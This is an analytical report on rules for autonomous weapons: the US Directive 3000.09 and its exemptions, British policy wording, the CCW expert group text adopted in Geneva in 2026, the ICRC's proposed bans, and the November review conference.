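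Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called the 2023 revision the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. In a Pentagon news article, an unnamed official described it as "a clarification, not a major change", and the central sentence did stay the same. In October 2026 Outlook India still described the directive as US policy. According to Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Hegseth has since announced Project Meridian, an initiative on future autonomous weapons, and its leaders include Elon Musk. The initiative could lead to new rules, but the announcement did not change the directive.

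### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

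The officials must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for more input. They also need a legal review, plans for realistic tests and later the results of those tests, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, the weapon needs new approvals.

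Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

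Exempting defensive weapons makes sense because an incoming missile gives the crew little time and usually has nobody on board. But a piloted aircraft also counts as equipment. Phalanx would qualify for the exemption, and Patriot probably would in many of its uses, although both have shot down friendly aircraft. A review of what else would be flying nearby might have been useful for these systems.

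Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They must still be tested and allow appropriate human judgement. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons, but the directive gives no power to waive the judgement requirement.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide US policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

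### Software that only proposes targets

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software such as Maven, which combines intelligence and shows possible targets on a map, does not fire anything, so officials can treat it as outside the rule. One could argue that Maven is part of a weapon system, because it passes strike requests to the units that fire and the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system.

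Winning that argument would change little, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already allows software to identify possible targets and point them out to operators, as long as operators keep control over the decision to select targets. Such a weapon would not need the senior review, and the directive does not say how closely the operator must examine a proposed target.

Maven is still subject to other rules, including the law of war and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. The first principle is that staff should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but "appropriate" is again undefined.

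### The wording applied to four systems

Suppose that US forces used each of the following systems and nobody independently reviewed the evidence behind the target. This is hypothetical for Lavender and the drone because the directive does not bind other countries.

| System | Status under the directive | Human decision an official could cite | Could the official truthfully say the rule was met? |
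|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | The captain chose the mode and the limits | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area | Autonomous, needs senior approval or a waiver | A commander chose the area, the time and the kind of target | Yes, after approval or a waiver |
| Lavender | Probably not a weapon system | An officer approved each name | Yes for the weapon used, while the list would fall outside the rule |
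| Maven | Probably not a weapon system | A commander approved each strike | Yes for the weapon used, while the proposal would fall outside the rule |

The official's statement would also be a fair description of human control over Phalanx. The captain decides when the ship needs automatic fire, and reviewing each missile would defeat the purpose of the gun. However, the directive requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a sailor probably can't stop the first burst. The Navy therefore has to regard the damage from one mistaken burst as acceptable, and whether it is depends on what is behind the target.

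The drone's case depends on how tightly its commander limits the search. The directive requires the drone to stay within the commander's limits on time and area, but it sets no maximum for either. The official could say that a human exercised judgement in both a ten-minute search of one wood and a two-day search of a province. The senior reviewers would have to decide whether the longer search was "appropriate".

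With Lavender, the official could point out that a person approved every name and that the crew dropped an ordinary bomb on a target a person had selected. This would be true even if the officer had spent 20 seconds checking that the target was a man. It would not show that the strike was lawful, because the law of war separately requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. On paper, the Israeli military's rules are stricter on this point than Directive 3000.09 because they require an analyst to examine the evidence.

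Minab shows the same problem with Maven. Commanders could approve the site as a target, and US missiles could hit the coordinates they were given, without anyone reopening the old database record. The directive's sentence on judgement would not have required anyone to compare that record with a recent satellite picture.

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to regulate all targeting. Other rules govern intelligence and civilian harm. Officials therefore can't use the directive as evidence that someone carefully reviewed a target proposed by software.

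### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

British policy uses a similarly flexible phrase. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

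These statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" excludes weapons that attack by themselves within preset limits, which the Red Cross definition would count as autonomous. Under that narrower meaning, a British official could truthfully say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons while the Royal Navy operated Phalanx guns in automatic mode.

Britain has been building faster targeting networks. Its 2025 defence review announced a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a ship might find a target for a drone to attack. If people select the targets, the 2022 phrase about weapons that select their own targets does not obviously apply to the network's software. If a weapon selects them, the phrase applies, but the human involvement could still consist of limits set in advance.

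In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raised concerns in November about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. He also criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. This objection is serious for a policy that depends on context, because a ministry that doesn't know whom its strikes have killed can't tell whether the human involvement was adequate.

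### The text agreed in Geneva

States have been trying to agree on common wording about lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed. The elements are not a treaty. The UN's disarmament office lists them as part of the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

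The definition depends on what a weapon can do. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore count as autonomous even while its crew kept it in manual mode.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes what the draft paragraph on human control contained on 1 September:

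- oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person can assess whether the use is legal and ethical;
- limits on such things as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- an assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission's parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

None of these required a person to approve each target. Phalanx could satisfy all four in automatic mode. Ukraine reportedly tested drones without a radio link near Bakhmut. Those drones would have been less likely to meet the last requirement, unless a built-in timer counted as a way to deactivate them.

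The wording changed during the final days. In August the ICRC described the draft as requiring "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch, which saw the chair's proposed revisions, strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both nouns. By the evening of 4 September, Turkey was using the phrase "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same order when he presented the adopted text a week later. The new order makes "human" clearly apply only to judgement. A government could argue that software which keeps a drone inside a boundary counts as control, and that a person exercised judgement by drawing the boundary.

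According to another United Nations transcript, the chair also told the preparatory meeting that the purpose of this control and judgement was to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". An automatic transcript is weak evidence of exact word order, but two speakers used the same order.

### Who weakened the text, and whether it leaves out policing

The UN text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets. Its definition has always excluded Lavender and Maven, which propose targets, and the draft of 1 September contained no duty to review their proposals. The UN documents therefore do not support some critics' claim that states weakened such a duty.

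States weakened the draft rules on autonomous weapons. By July, the draft no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature. On 3 September, the chair told delegates that he had deleted another paragraph, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations had objected that the word "shall" made the paragraph sound like a treaty, but changing it to "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward.

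A week after the adoption, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. Gault blames Russian and American diplomats and links to a Washington Post investigation. His account is less reliable on the details, since he calls the text a treaty that the UN tried to pass. The meeting records show which states wanted a limited text. Turkey stated that the references to control created no new legal standards, and Russia rejected additional restrictions. But the records do not show that the United States or Russia proposed the changes to the sentence on human control.

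The critics are right that policing is left out. Human Rights Watch had welcomed a draft reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war) because it left room for human rights law. Human rights law governs how police may use force. The chair's later phrase refers only to law that applies in armed conflict. Some human rights law still applies during a war, but the phrase doesn't cover an autonomous police robot in peacetime. Much of this gap exists because the convention itself covers armed conflict and not riots or isolated violence.

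Israel also welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the draft definition during the final session, according to a United Nations transcript. Read literally, those words would leave out an automatic turret that fires only tear gas.

### A treaty or existing law

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It sees no convincing reason for additional bans. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument and says even the word "must" in the agreed text refers only to duties that each state already has.

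There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions, whatever the weapon. A broad ban on autonomous weapons might also stop armies from using software that hits the intended tank more reliably than a pilot whose video link is failing.

Austria replies that states need legal clarity, because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The American and British phrases illustrate the problem, since each lets a government decide how much involvement is enough. Existing law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, but it does not limit the area a drone may search or require that someone be able to call it back. A treaty could set such limits, but it would do less to restrain governments that already break clear rules, and other states would find it hard to verify a software setting they can't see.

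In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half, but the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a strong enough basis for negotiations, but it wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or have a target profile that represents people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

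The ICRC argues against autonomous weapons that target people because they endanger civilians and also wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are protected too. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking these soldiers. It also expects that weapons built for war would spread to police forces, which may normally use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

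Under these proposals, Phalanx could keep firing at missiles and a Harpy could still look for military radars, as long as users could predict and limit the effects. They would ban the "Terminator" drones that reportedly attacked soldiers near Bakhmut, and a border gun that fired automatically at intruders. A drone that looked for propane tanks would also break the rules, because a propane tank is not military by nature.

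Under the ICRC's proposal, armies would lose a real military advantage because they could not use an autonomous weapon against infantry, even in an area that civilians had left, or against civilian trucks that an enemy was using to carry ammunition. Supporters of such weapons could argue that this would put more of an army's own soldiers at risk. The ICRC responds that a person or a truck can become protected from attack before the weapon strikes.

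The two additions would not affect Lavender or Maven, but the ICRC has separate concerns about that kind of software. Laurent Gisel, who leads the ICRC's legal work on warfare, told Gault that tired soldiers under stress tend to trust machines, and that faster targeting raises doubts about how much control people keep. He wants specific limits on any support system that removes a person from the steps leading to a strike.

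### The November conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol, though Ukraine has reportedly tested autonomous weapons in the war.

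The states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. That could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but no state committed to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group only had to formulate elements. It does not resolve the main dispute, and the group must still decide by consensus. Diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions in November, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. A diplomat from a country that favours new law found the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

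In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations, according to the ICRC. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, and some observers say that states should prepare to do so. Opponents of anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the convention had produced only partial limits. Their 1997 treaty banned the mines outright, and most states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did.
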